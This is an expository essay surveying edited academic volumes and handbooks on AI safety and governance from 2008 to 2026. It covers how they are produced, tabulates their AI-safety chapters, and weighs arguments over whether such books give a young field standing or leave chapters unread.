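# Edited academic volumes and handbooks on AI safety and AI governance

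## What edited volumes and handbooks are, and the main ones on AI safety and governance

An edited volume is a scholarly book in which one or more editors collect chapters by different authors. A handbook is an edited volume meant to survey a whole field, usually with chapters its editors invited. Academic publishers have issued both kinds on AI safety (research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control) and on AI governance (the study and practice of steering AI through laws, institutions, norms and company policies). The earliest main volume, from 2008, has one chapter on the dangers of AI. At least three handbooks on AI governance or AI ethics came out in 2026 alone.

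### The kinds of scholarly book

In *The Edited Collection* (2020), a short book on the format and its reputation, Peter Webster defines an edited collection, or edited volume, by three criteria. It contains pieces by different authors, each about as long as a journal article, which rules out encyclopaedias. One or more editors decide what goes in, and they may press authors to fit their chapters to the common theme. The publisher packages and sells the result as one coherent book, which rules out special issues of journals.

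A good AI example is *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). Its editors, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, invited computer scientists, philosophers, economists and others to assess the conjecture that AI or some other technology will cause runaway growth in intelligence. The editors' influence shows in the contents list on Steinhart's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, where 17 of the 20 chapters have at least one short reply by another writer. For instance, the economist Robin Hanson replies to a chapter on the evidence for an intelligence explosion, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil replies to one called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

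Handbooks meet all three of Webster's tests, but their editors work in a different order, defining the subject tightly and dividing it into parts before looking for someone to write each part. Webster notes that handbooks rarely grow out of a conference or an open call, and that publishers tend to reserve them for subjects people already think important. Emerging fields seldom get one, so Oxford University Press's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025 printing) is something of an exception. It has 49 chapters in nine sections, and one or two of its seven editors are in charge of each section.

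A monograph is a scholarly book written throughout by the same author or authors. The *UK Research and Innovation open access policy*, from Britain's public research funder, adds that it should make an original contribution on one topic or theme. Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025) is an interview about one such book with its author. The book is on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. The author divides the problem into three axes (objectives, information and principals), argues that it is urgent because a few powerful actors build and deploy AI, and leaves superintelligence to an appendix. A single author can organise a subject around one view in this way. The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* could not, and did not try to. They gave four of the 20 chapters to a part on a singularity of artificial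 superintelligence and six to a part called "Skepticism".

A reprint is a text that came out somewhere else first, and a reprint collection is a book made up of such texts. Webster leaves readers and anthologies out of his definition, as Martin Eve observes in *The Edited Collection and Its Discontents* (2020), a review of Webster's book. UKRI likewise counts a text as a book chapter only if the book is its first formal publication. None of the main AI volumes consists wholly of reprints. The nearest thing is the first part of Routledge's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy edited. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wrote one of its chapters, says in an endorsement that the first 11 of its 28 chapters have more or less the status of modern classics, while the other 17 are new. One of the 11 is "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"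 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Four years earlier the same piece had come out in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, as MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) announced. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was Yudkowsky's employer.)

Conference proceedings record an event. According to Webster, organisers usually presume that every paper will be included if it passes a basic quality check, and the texts change little between the talk and publication. In December 2024, the Institute for Philosophy and Social Theory hosted a conference in Belgrade called "Ethics of AI Alignment" and published a *Book of Abstracts* (2024) as a record of it. The book contains abstracts rather than full papers, but it illustrates the difference between proceedings and an edited volume. Eight months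 later, one of its editors, Ana Lipij, was among three people seeking authors for two edited volumes with the same main title as the conference. An edited volume may well begin at a conference, but UKRI requires that the editors construct it "as a publication in its own right".

### From proposal to print

Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, describes its proposal process in a guide for authors called *Getting Started*. The editors of a planned volume send a proposal with a detailed description, the intended audience and a timeframe. The publisher's staff review it, sometimes with outside help, which usually takes a few weeks. If they like it, they offer a contract.

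Publishers often sign a contract for an edited volume before most of it is written. The clearest AI example is *Call for Chapters* (Bojic, Eric and Lipij, 2025), posted to an International Communication Association forum on 31 July 2025. The editors already had two volumes under contract for a Springer series, The International Library of Ethics, Law and Technology: *Ethics of AI Alignment: Rethinking Society Beyond Human* and *Ethics of AI Alignment: The Challenge of International Alignment*. They had confirmed a number of contributors and wanted up to ten more. Applicants had one month, until 31 August, to send an abstract of no more than 200 words. The suggested topics ranged from the theoretical foundations of AI ethics through existential implications to AI "in Creative and Applied Domains", and the editors called the list indicative.

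Springer therefore accepted both books without knowing who would write much of them. This is not improper, and the publisher can still reject a finished manuscript. But reviewers of the proposal could not have assessed chapters that had no author yet, so others, mostly the three editors, must judge those chapters almost entirely at later stages.

Editors can instead invite authors, as they usually do for handbooks, but this also takes time. The *Editors' Preface* (2020) to *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* dates the idea for the book to late 2017 and the invitations to the summer of 2018. The book was published in July 2020.

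The authors then write their chapters, and the editors follow up with them. *Edited Volumes*, Cambridge University Press's guide for its editors, says that the editor sets the length of each chapter and keeps authors to it, makes sure every chapter arrives on time, makes the style and layout consistent, compiles the index and finds replacements for authors who cannot finish. Every contributor must also sign a contract. Cambridge cannot legally print a chapter without one, so a missing signature can hold up a finished chapter. Webster's book opens with two invented young editors who have received only seven of twelve full drafts on the day they are due.

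Edited volumes differ most from journals in how they are reviewed. Under Springer Nature's *Book Publishing Policies*, the volume editors are responsible for reviewing and approving every contribution. Springer's staff then assess the whole manuscript and "may" send it to outside reviewers. In *Getting Started*, Springer promises a review by one or more experts, taking 60 days on average, but its policy allows an expert to be an in-house subject specialist. The policy requires editors of conference proceedings, but not of edited volumes, to describe the review process, give the number of reviews per paper and document the evaluations, which Springer may ask to see.

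Practice varies a good deal beyond that minimum. Contributors sometimes review one another's chapters, which Eve thinks has advantages because reviewers want the chapters published beside their own to be good. Eve also raises a problem that no rule about reviewers would fix. To sell a volume, its editors have to argue that every part is essential, which makes it awkward to reject one later.

Springer usually takes two to six months to turn an accepted manuscript into a book, including ten days for the proofs. With a few weeks for the proposal and 60 days for the review, the publisher's part takes about five to nine months. If other publishers work at a similar pace, a volume that takes three years is probably with its authors and editors for most of that time.

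Some publishers release chapters on their websites before the printed book exists, a practice called online-first publication. Princeton University Library's catalogue record for Oxford University Press's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022) describes a handbook "currently in development", to which the press adds chapters as they pass review. The first went online by February 2022, and Oxford University Press (2024) dates the hardback to April 2024. Early authors don't have to wait for the whole book, but the dates can be misleading. The handbook's official online date is that of its first chapter, so a chapter published a year later can look a year older than it is. *Singularity Hypotheses* has a smaller discrepancy, with a copyright date of 2012 and a publication date of April 2013.

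### The main volumes

The early books approached AI safety through either the study of catastrophes or speculation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) took the first approach. Bostrom, who led the Oxford institute, edited it with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Its 26 experts cover asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, totalitarianism and many other topics, and Yudkowsky wrote the only chapter on AI.

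*Singularity Hypotheses* and *The Technological Singularity* (2017) both focus on the idea of a technological singularity. The 2017 book is the odder of the two. It opens with two chapters by Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala on the risks of a singularity and possible responses, and it includes a technical research agenda by two MIRI researchers on aligning machine intelligence with human interests. It also has a psychoanalytic approach to the singularity, a chapter on whether anyone could patent it, and a chapter of blog posts. The appendix reprints an essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge.

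*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) surveys AI as a science, with chapters on neural networks, vision, language and robotics. The last chapter, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is only partly about safety. According to the abstract that MIRI reproduced, it also covers near-term ethical issues and the moral status of machines. Yampolskiy's 2018 book was the first of these volumes with AI safety both in its title and as the subject of most of its contents. Its chapters vary widely in kind and quality.

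The later books focus on other subjects. Cambridge University Press's *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) devotes whole parts to liability, discrimination, data protection, corporate governance, healthcare and armed conflict. Its only chapter plainly about AI safety, "Automating Supervision of AI Delegates", is by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, and Richard Ngo. Open Book Publishers' *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) returned to the 2008 theme with 11 commissioned chapters and is free to read online. Its editors, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treat new technology as one driver of risk alongside environmental breakdown, natural disasters and nuclear weapons.

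Edward Elgar's *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the more tightly defined of the 2026 handbooks, with an introduction and 23 further chapters. In *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the editors, Furendal and Lundgren (2026), define global governance as the formal and informal institutions, norms, networks and practices through which people organise collective action beyond the nation state. Some chapters are empirical and explain existing arrangements, including the EU's AI Act seen from outside Europe, China's "agile" approach, Japan's Hiroshima AI Process, technical standards and the role of technology companies. Others are normative and use ethical and philosophical theory to judge those arrangements, including one on political legitimacy.

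*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) had already divided its research agenda into the same empirical and normative halves. Five of the six people who wrote it contributed to the handbook, two of them as editors. So the book seems more like a continuation of their research programme, with more authors, than a neutral survey of a finished field, which may be unavoidable for a handbook on an emerging subject.

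Springer's *AI and Ethics Handbook* (2026) covers a much wider range of topics. Its editor, Larry Medsker, brings together academics, practitioners and people from civil society on policy, fairness, transparency, accountability and social impact. The listed subjects include critical AI literacy, the governance of generative AI and the ethics of agentic systems, which act with some independence on a user's behalf. According to a Swiss bookseller's listing, the book uses everyday language that technical and non-technical professionals can follow, and closely examines intentional and unintentional misuse. That listing gave a release date of 6 March 2026, while a German shop's listing gave 13 August and a length of 991 pages.

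One of its chapters, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff, Saade and colleagues, 2026), is about protecting children and young people when companies develop generative AI. This is a different subject from the loss of control that worried Yampolskiy's contributors, so the word "safety" in the title can mislead anyone searching a catalogue. It is chapter 18 and ends on page 354. At that rate of about 20 pages a chapter, the whole book would have around 50 chapters.

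In the table, a chapter counts as AI safety if its title, or the heading of its part of the book, concerns dangerous behaviour by AI systems or ways of keeping them safe and under control. The counts are rough. Someone else might get figures that differ by one or two for most books, and by more for the 2018 book.

| Year | Volume | Editors | Publisher | Chapters | On AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
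| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Bostrom, Ćirković | Oxford University Press | 22 | 1 |
| 2012 | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Eden, Moor, Søraker, Steinhart | Springer | 20 | 6 |
| 2014 | *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* | Frankish, Ramsey | Cambridge University Press | 15 | 1 (in part) |
| 2017 | *The Technological Singularity* | Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong | Springer | 14 | 4 |
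| 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* | Yampolskiy | Chapman & Hall, sold by Routledge | 28 | about 21 |
| 2022 | *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* | Voeneky, Kellmeyer, Mueller, Burgard | Cambridge University Press | 28 | 1 |
| 2023 | *The Era of Global Risk* | Beard, Rees, Richards, Rios Rojas | Open Book Publishers | 11 | a minority |
| 2024 | *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* | Bullock, Chen, Himmelreich, Hudson, Korinek, Young, Zhang | Oxford University Press | 49 | about 3 |
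| 2026 | *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Furendal, Lundgren | Edward Elgar | 24 | 0 |
| 2026 | *AI and Ethics Handbook* | Medsker | Springer | about 50 | small, by its description |

The share of chapters on AI safety fell after 2018. About 33 of the 99 chapters in the five volumes published through 2018 are on AI safety, compared with about 4 of the 101 chapters in the three later volumes with an exact figure. Most of the early safety chapters are in Yampolskiy's book, but without it the early share is still about one in six, compared with one in twenty-five afterwards.

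The contributors changed along with the subject. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote at least one chapter in each of the first five books, and Bostrom and Yampolskiy each wrote for or edited three of them. The early volumes largely drew on the same small group of writers on superintelligence, along with critics and people from neighbouring fields. The later books are mostly about law, ethics and policy, and political scientists, lawyers and philosophers wrote much of them. Two other handbooks fit this pattern. Nathalie Smuha edited *The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with a part on fairness, moral responsibility, power and sustainability. *The Palgrave Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers philosophical, legal and applied questions in 898 pages.

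Since 2018, no publisher in this list has brought out another volume with AI safety as its main subject, so any benefit from handbooks has gone mainly to the study of governance and ethics. The table doesn't show that interest in AI safety has declined, however, because books on governance naturally focus on governance, and a title can leave out much of what a chapter covers. For example, the Oxford handbook opens with an overview by Allan Dafoe, whose research includes the risks of advanced AI, but the count leaves it out because its title doesn't mention them.

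Scholars disagree about how much edited volumes benefit a field. Some hold that they give a young field a shared overview and academic standing, meaning that universities, journals, libraries and hiring committees accept it as a legitimate subject of research. Others hold that chapters come out slowly, are reviewed unevenly, and reach few readers. Webster sets out these complaints at length, disputes most of them, and defends edited volumes in general as having their own role in communicating research. The two sides disagree on five points: how consistent the chapters are in quality, how late the books come out, whether other researchers cite them, whether people read them, and whether they bring standing to the field and to their contributors.

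## The case that edited volumes give a young field academic standing

People who defend edited volumes on AI safety tend to make three claims together. They say a volume shows newcomers how far the field extends and what its researchers disagree about, gives the subject an academic publisher's backing, and brings together people who would otherwise publish in separate places. A book could describe the field poorly and still give it standing, so each claim needs its own evidence. All three grew out of an older defence of edited volumes in general, which came mostly from the humanities.

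### The general defence

In *Writing for edited collections represents a model for a creative academic community*, Webster defends edited collections as a form of scholarly community, arguing that each contributor takes on obligations to everyone else in the book. Contributors let an editor shape their work to fit the whole, and they deliver on time or withdraw early, because one late chapter delays everybody. They also take a risk, trusting the others to do the same and the editor to turn down weak work. Webster thinks universities discourage this because they want to avoid any risk in research assessment.

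Webster has some evidence that scholars feel torn between the good of their discipline and their own careers. In late 2018 he surveyed 363 people, mostly in the humanities. When he asked about the good of their discipline, just under a third called book chapters essential and only 4% said to avoid them. When he asked about careers, four times as many called chapters a waste of time. The most common answer to the first question, though, was that the format doesn't matter (38%). Humanities scholars are also receptive to edited volumes, whereas many AI safety researchers are computer scientists, who mostly publish in conference proceedings.

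Webster's (2020) best example of an edited volume bringing different kinds of contributors together is a 1994 history of Chichester Cathedral, edited by the cathedral's own archivist. Specialists wrote the medieval chapters, the deputy county archivist covered the archives, and clergy wrote about the twentieth century. Webster calls the edited volume "probably the only" way to bring such people together. But the 1995 Canterbury volume, which took more than a decade to plan, had an overwhelmingly academic team, so the format allows this mix but doesn't guarantee it.

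Defenders of edited volumes in education and some other social sciences make a more practical case. Supervisors send new students to a handbook first because it lays out a topic and its main disputes in one place. Teachers assign chapters and practitioners read them, and much of that use never shows up in citation counts. A handbook also costs less than a set of journal subscriptions, which matters to libraries in poorer countries.

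Terry Clague (2015), a senior publisher at Routledge, defends edited volumes against the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who had argued that writing a chapter amounts to burying one's research. He admits a commercial interest, since Routledge sells these books. He compares journal articles to hit singles and an edited volume to an album, on which a listener may grow to love a song that first sounded like filler. Similarly, a publisher may accept a book for one or two chapters and find years later that others matter more, and those others might never have been published on their own. Readers who come for one chapter may also find another. Chapters don't have to fit a journal's narrow scope, so authors have more freedom, which Clague thinks makes work across disciplines easier.

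Much of this is hard to check, as Clague more or less accepts. Clague ends by suggesting that some of the greatest things in life are unmeasurable. That may well be true of albums, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular set of books helped its field.

### Why AI safety might need such books

AI safety has more to gain from edited volumes than most fields because so much of its literature began on blogs and forums. This was partly deliberate. The founders of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning AI, wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that they chose an online forum because it allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in Pablo, 2022, on the Effective Altruism Forum). However, an outsider may not know which posts to read or how far to trust them.

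Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), argued in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* that academic publication would make the institute's views look "less cult-like and more academically credible". He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and thought it hadn't caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He suspected this was partly because the institute had never published in academic journals or written in academic language. He thought doing so would also let it answer common questions in one short paper, so that newcomers didn't have to read dozens of interdependent blog posts, and would attract criticism, some of it useful.

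Muehlhauser was writing about journals, but his reasons carry over to edited volumes, and he later co-wrote a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*. He also argued the other side, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. By June 2012 he agreed with neither post. He thought that most of the research happened in conversation and on mailing lists, but that papers were still worth writing because busy academics use peer review to decide what to read. He had also been asking people who worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) what had influenced them. He reported that many owed a great deal to Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or to a paper by Bostrom. This is fairly direct evidence that chapters can recruit people, but it is limited, because his survey was informal and unfinished, and the two people he named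 had been drawn in by Bostrom's paper, a journal article.

Edited volumes also get into library catalogues, which forum posts normally don't. This benefit is more modest but more certain. The British Library lists Yampolskiy's 2018 volume under subject headings that include the safety measures and the moral aspects of artificial intelligence, and the University of the Philippines offers the book online.

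The 2018 volume had a larger aim. Its publisher, CRC Press, stated in a description for library catalogues that no similar book covered the technical side of the subject from a computer science perspective, and that competing books were philosophical and for general readers. On its website, CRC Press calls the book the first edited volume on the challenges of building safe and secure advanced AI. The chapters range from opinion essays to formal work on algorithms, a mixture few journals would publish.

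Whether Yampolskiy's book was the first depends on how the claim is worded. Müller (2016) had already introduced *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same publisher, as "the first edited volume on the risks of AI". Some of its papers were technical, including one by Yampolskiy on how to stop an AI system from finding a shortcut to satisfy its own goals. Yampolskiy's book was much larger, with 28 chapters against Müller's 11 papers and an editorial, and it concentrated more on engineering.

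### The volume as a map

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a 36-page chapter in *The Era of Global Risk*, may be the best overview of the field in any of these volumes. It divides the history of AI existential safety into three eras. Until about 2000, writers such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Vinge speculated with little theory or evidence to go on. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to reason more formally, treating an advanced AI system as an agent that maximises expected value, and research centres and online communities formed. The third era began shortly after 2014, when Bostrom's monograph *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks) attracted talent and money, and researchers turned increasingly to experiments.

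Burden and colleagues then describe the main lines of current research. Two of them, iterated amplification and debate, are ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two others are interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and embedded agency, a mathematical approach to agents that are part of the world they act in. The chapter also covers safety benchmarks and the main objections to the older arguments for AI risk. A newcomer could read it in an evening and learn the field's vocabulary and several of its disputes.

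None of those four research lines appears in a chapter title in the 2018 volume. Yampolskiy is hardly to blame, since most of the work that Burden and colleagues cite for them came out in 2018 or later, but it shows how quickly a book on this field can go out of date. Burden and colleagues' own chapter has the same problem. It calls the large language models of the time "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks", though it came out on 23 August 2023, when ChatGPT was almost nine months old.

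Reviewers also disagreed about who could use the 2018 book. CRC Press quotes a review in the journal *International Affairs* that recommends it to students, and another by J. Beidler, an emeritus professor, who calls it a comprehensive look at an emerging field but best suited to specialists. CRC Press presents it as an advantage that readers can take the chapters in any order or skip them. That is probably true for specialists, but beginners may want to be told where to start.

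The claim that edited volumes map the field would be weaker if a volume left out large areas that researchers were already publishing on when it went to press. It would also be weaker if newcomers learned the field from online courses, forums and *Superintelligence*, and hardly ever from an edited volume. University syllabuses would be a good place to check, because they record what teachers assign.

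### The volume as a certificate

*Singularity Hypotheses* was meant to answer the many commentators who doubted the scholarly rigor of singularity forecasts. Some early readers thought it had succeeded. In an endorsement on Springer's page, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had finally become a scientifically and socially acceptable topic. David Wood, who chaired London Futurists, saw signs of a rigorous new field and suggested that people might call it "Singularity Studies".

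About a year after the Springer volume appeared, Müller (2014) wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that the word "singularity" was "pretty much discredited in academic circles". Springer's name on the book had evidently not changed his mind about the word, but he took the underlying questions seriously enough to edit research on superintelligence himself. The book may therefore have helped the subject a little, if not the word, but its influence is hard to separate from everything else happening at the time.

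The history of Müller's own book suggests that academic standing can come before the book. It began as a conference in Oxford in December 2012, which received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Nine papers, one of them by an invited speaker, then passed a further review and appeared in a journal issue in 2014. According to Müller, they were downloaded about 20,000 times from the journal's site in the first year. The publishers noticed and suggested a book combining the journal issue with some newer material. In this case the work gained its standing through the conference and the journal, and the book resulted from their success. If most of the volumes came about like this, the certificate claim would have cause and effect the wrong way round. Webster also observes that publishers tend to keep handbooks for subjects people already think important, which lends some support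 to this reading.

The history by Burden and colleagues also gives the claim little support, despite its title. They describe a formal academic discipline emerging from vague early worries and credit the recent surge largely to *Superintelligence* and deep learning. Edited volumes play no part in their explanation. Their notes cite a dozen posts on the Alignment Forum but none of the earlier edited volumes on AI. They cite Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", for example, from the 2008 conference proceedings rather than the 2018 volume that reprints it.

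Still, their chapter appears in a volume co-edited by the astronomer Martin Rees. They recall that Rees, in an earlier book, had placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". That he later co-edited a book containing this chapter is a sign of how respectable research on AI risk had become, whatever the cause.

Some researchers still feel that the field lacks certification. In 2026, *An alignment journal: coming soon* announced a peer-reviewed journal that pays its reviewers and has them sign their reviews. *An alignment journal: features and policies* explains that existing academic venues can be slow and opaque, while forums lack "legible certification". A defender of edited volumes could reply that a journal certifies individual papers, while a book certifies a whole subject. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, which would then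 fail if university departments, journal editors and hiring committees had accepted the subject before the main books came out, or if they ignored the books afterwards.

### The volume as a meeting of authors

*Singularity Hypotheses* is again the clearest case, because it printed replies. The contents list in *The Singularity Hypothesis* includes replies by the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú to Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm, and by the AI researcher Aaron Sloman to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Without the book, Muehlhauser and Helm might have waited a long time for an academic philosopher to publish a response.

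Müller wanted something similar in 2016. He added two new papers to the ones from the journal. Daniel Dewey examined how to reduce the danger from a sudden jump to superintelligence, and Mark Bishop argued that there is no good reason to fear existential risk from AI and that people should worry about its military uses instead. Müller saw a divide opening between people concerned with existential risk and those concerned with the ordinary ethics of AI. He wrote "We need to talk" because each side had much to learn from the other.

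Contributors to the same book don't necessarily talk to each other, though, and when they do, it doesn't always go well. In his 2014 editorial, Müller complained that discussions of the singularity encouraged "vitriolic exchanges". His example was the printed comments in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the feature that made that book most like a real meeting. He was introducing a rival collection at the time, which may have made him a harsh judge.

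The divide hasn't closed since. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures a network of authors in AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, where a shortest path is the fewest links that connect one author to another. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, overall connectivity collapsed. If edited volumes had mixed the two groups widely, the links should depend less on so few people. But nobody knows how the network would look without the books, and most volumes since 2018 have had very few chapters on AI safety, so they gave the two groups little chance to meet.

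A fairer test would compare pairs of authors who first appeared together in one of these volumes with similar pairs who never shared a book, counting how often each pair later cited each other or wrote together. If there were no difference, the claim that these volumes bring authors together would be very hard to defend.

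## The case that a book chapter is a poor place for research

Critics of edited volumes can accept much of that defence and still advise against writing for one. They argue that other researchers can't easily find or get hold of individual chapters, so even a good one may go unread. Bishop, the psychologist whom Clague was answering, made the best-known statement of this view in an August 2012 blog post, *How to bury your academic writing*.

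### Bishop's analysis of her own papers

Bishop had long suspected that her book chapters went unnoticed, and she used Google Scholar to check. She could see each paper's citation count but couldn't download the counts, so she ranked her papers instead, giving higher ranks to those with more citations. She marked each one as a journal article or a book chapter.

She also tried to rule out other explanations. Chapters tend to review or theorise, while articles tend to report new data, so she separated her empirical journal articles from her theoretical and review ones. Recent papers have had little time to be cited, so she left out everything published after 2007. She excluded unusual items such as book reviews too. Among the remaining papers, citation rank had no overall correlation with year of publication.

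The chapters still came out far below the articles. Bishop's theoretical and review articles in journals did as well as her empirical ones, so the kind of writing couldn't explain the gap. Quality was harder to rule out, because chapters often aren't peer reviewed. She doubted that quality was the reason, since she thought the chapters contained some of her best writing, but that was only her own judgement.

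Bishop showed the gap in a graph but gave no figure for it in her text. Anderson (2012), in *Bury Your Writing*, put the chapters' citation rank at about a third of the articles', which doesn't mean they had a third of the citations. If Bishop had 90 papers, ranked from 1 (least cited) to 90 (most cited), chapters might average 20 and articles 60 whether the articles had three times as many citations or thirty times as many. One reader who commented on Bishop's post reported that their own chapters got about a tenth as many citations as their articles.

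Bishop concluded that the author of a chapter might as well write it and then "bury it in a hole in the ground", because most researchers now ignored anything they couldn't download. They had once come across books in libraries, but she couldn't remember when she had last visited her own university's library. In the comments she added that three months spent on a chapter could have gone to other work. She would now choose a special issue of a journal for a themed collection.

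The evidence comes from one person's list of publications. Bishop acknowledged this weakness and said that a proper test would need many more authors. Comparing one author's chapters and articles does hold reputation and ability constant, but the result may not apply to other disciplines, and Bishop expected the humanities to differ. It may also not apply to other periods. Dunleavy (2023) points out in *Has Digital Open Access Made Book Chapters Comparable to Academic Journals?* that all of Bishop's chapters were in printed books behind paywalls.

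Psychology is close to the worst field for book chapters. The British Academy's *Open Access and Book Chapters* (2019) counts what British universities submitted to the 2014 national research assessment. In psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, they submitted 16 chapters and 9,086 journal articles. Philosophy and law each had about one chapter for every two or three articles. Computer science had 5,551 articles, 1,898 conference papers and 112 chapters, and the chapter count is probably too high because universities filed some papers from a 2012 AI conference as book chapters. These figures cover only the work universities chose to submit and don't directly measure citations, but they suggest that Bishop's warning applies better to technical AI safety than to AI governance, which has many lawyers and philosophers.

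There are exceptions even in the sciences. Another commenter had written three chapters for *Single Channel Recording*, a methods book that became the standard work for its specialists, and one of them was the commenter's only publication with over 1,000 citations. The commenter thought PDF copies on the web, "no doubt" illegal, might have helped. If so, this fits Bishop's explanation quite well.

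### The Scholarly Kitchen's reply

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, replied to Bishop on 28 August 2012 in The Scholarly Kitchen, the blog of the Society for Scholarly Publishing. He agreed that the gap existed and wrote that his own chapters seemed to "disappear under the waves like anvils". But he didn't think paywalls explained it, because publishers had worked out long ago how to help people find texts they have to pay for.

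He named four other causes. First, journals had split their issues into separately searchable articles, while books still kept their chapters inside a single product, so the catalogue data often described only the book. Second, journals reach readers regularly through email lists, aggregators and journal clubs, whereas a book comes out once. Third, regular publication gives search engines more data, with the same editors and topics recurring in every issue. Fourth, new findings bring press coverage and keen readers to a journal, and some of those readers go on to its review articles, but a chapter has no new findings published alongside it to attract readers.

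Anderson tested none of these, and he admitted that his own diagnosis probably fell short too. He and Bishop agree that readers fail to reach the chapter, but Bishop thinks this is mainly because they cannot open it, while Anderson thinks it is mainly because they never learn that it exists.

Two commenters on his post proposed a less flattering explanation. Phil Davis objected that Bishop had assumed chapters and articles were equally good, and he also distrusted Google Scholar's citation counts. David Wojick suggested that sources with higher rejection rates get more citations, because researchers like to cite prestigious sources, and that editors seldom reject a chapter. He guessed that conference papers would fall between chapters and articles, because organisers accept people before knowing what they will say, but he called the whole idea a conjecture.

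That guess doesn't fit AI, where the leading conferences are selective. The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted 163 of 563 papers in 2012, according to the British Academy. If Wojick is right about rejection, chapters should do even worse in AI than in most subjects, because they compete with two selective formats instead of one.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If Bishop is right, a chapter that is free to read should do about as well as a comparable article. If packaging is the cause, a chapter should catch up once it has its own web page and permanent identifier, even behind a paywall. If weak filtering is the cause, neither change should help much. Dunleavy reports that the bigger publishers now mostly give each chapter its own identifier, but he thinks closed chapters are still much harder to find and use than articles, partly because publishers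 promote the book as a whole. He edits an open-access press, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His comparison lists what readers and authors can do with each format but doesn't measure how often they do it.

### Closed chapters in AI safety

A closed chapter on AI safety competes with an unusually large supply of free texts. In *A daily routine I do for my AI safety research work*, an MIT doctoral student describes a typical reading habit. The student spends under 15 minutes each weekday checking Twitter, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and new titles in four subject areas on arXiv, the main website for AI preprints. These sources provide the regular broadcast that Anderson had in mind, but without a journal. The student would come across a chapter this way only if its author posted it on arXiv or someone discussed it online.

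One student's habits are weak evidence, but people who compile lists of the literature run into the same problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), by a former trader who posts as Corm, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm had the AI model Claude find about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about AI safety. Corm warns that this method underrepresents anything not on arXiv. The database is meant to let an AI model scan short summaries and choose which papers to read more closely, so neither the model nor a person using the database will find a chapter that is missing from it.

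An older database, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), accepted book chapters but had a different gap. Riedel and Deibel found most of their material by asking AI safety organisations what they had produced and by checking the references in review articles, and they acknowledged that they had no good way to find work by people outside those organisations. Both searches could easily miss a law professor's chapter in a handbook. So there is decent evidence that closed chapters are harder to find in this field, though it doesn't show how many readers they lose.

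The claim that chapters get lighter review rests mostly on opinion. A law professor told the British Academy that mentors advise younger colleagues not to publish too much in edited collections, because collections may lack the rigour of a journal's double-blind review. But Sandy Thatcher, commenting under Anderson's post, wrote that humanities and social science publishers review edited books as strictly as single-author ones and are likely to insist on dropping a seriously deficient chapter.

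In AI safety, the charge also depends on where the author would otherwise have put the work. A chapter may well get an easier review than a journal or selective conference paper, but it probably gets a harder one than a preprint or forum post, which needs no formal review before it goes online. Riedel and Deibel treated chapters in roughly this way. They listed chapters with preprints and white papers as work that needn't have passed peer review, but counted preprints as the only one of their formal categories with no peer or editorial review.

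Critics also say that a weak chapter lowers the standing of a strong one in the same book. This is plausible, because someone who knows nothing about a chapter may judge it by the others. One publisher told the British Academy that a collection is off-putting when its chapters vary in quality and "shoot off in different directions". A commenter on Bishop's post lost interest in the whole format after reading, as a doctoral student, some "dreadful" chapters that mostly rehashed their authors' earlier papers. Even Webster worries about a related problem, arguing on the LSE Impact Blog (2020) that a format with a bad reputation attracts weaker work, which then justifies the reputation.

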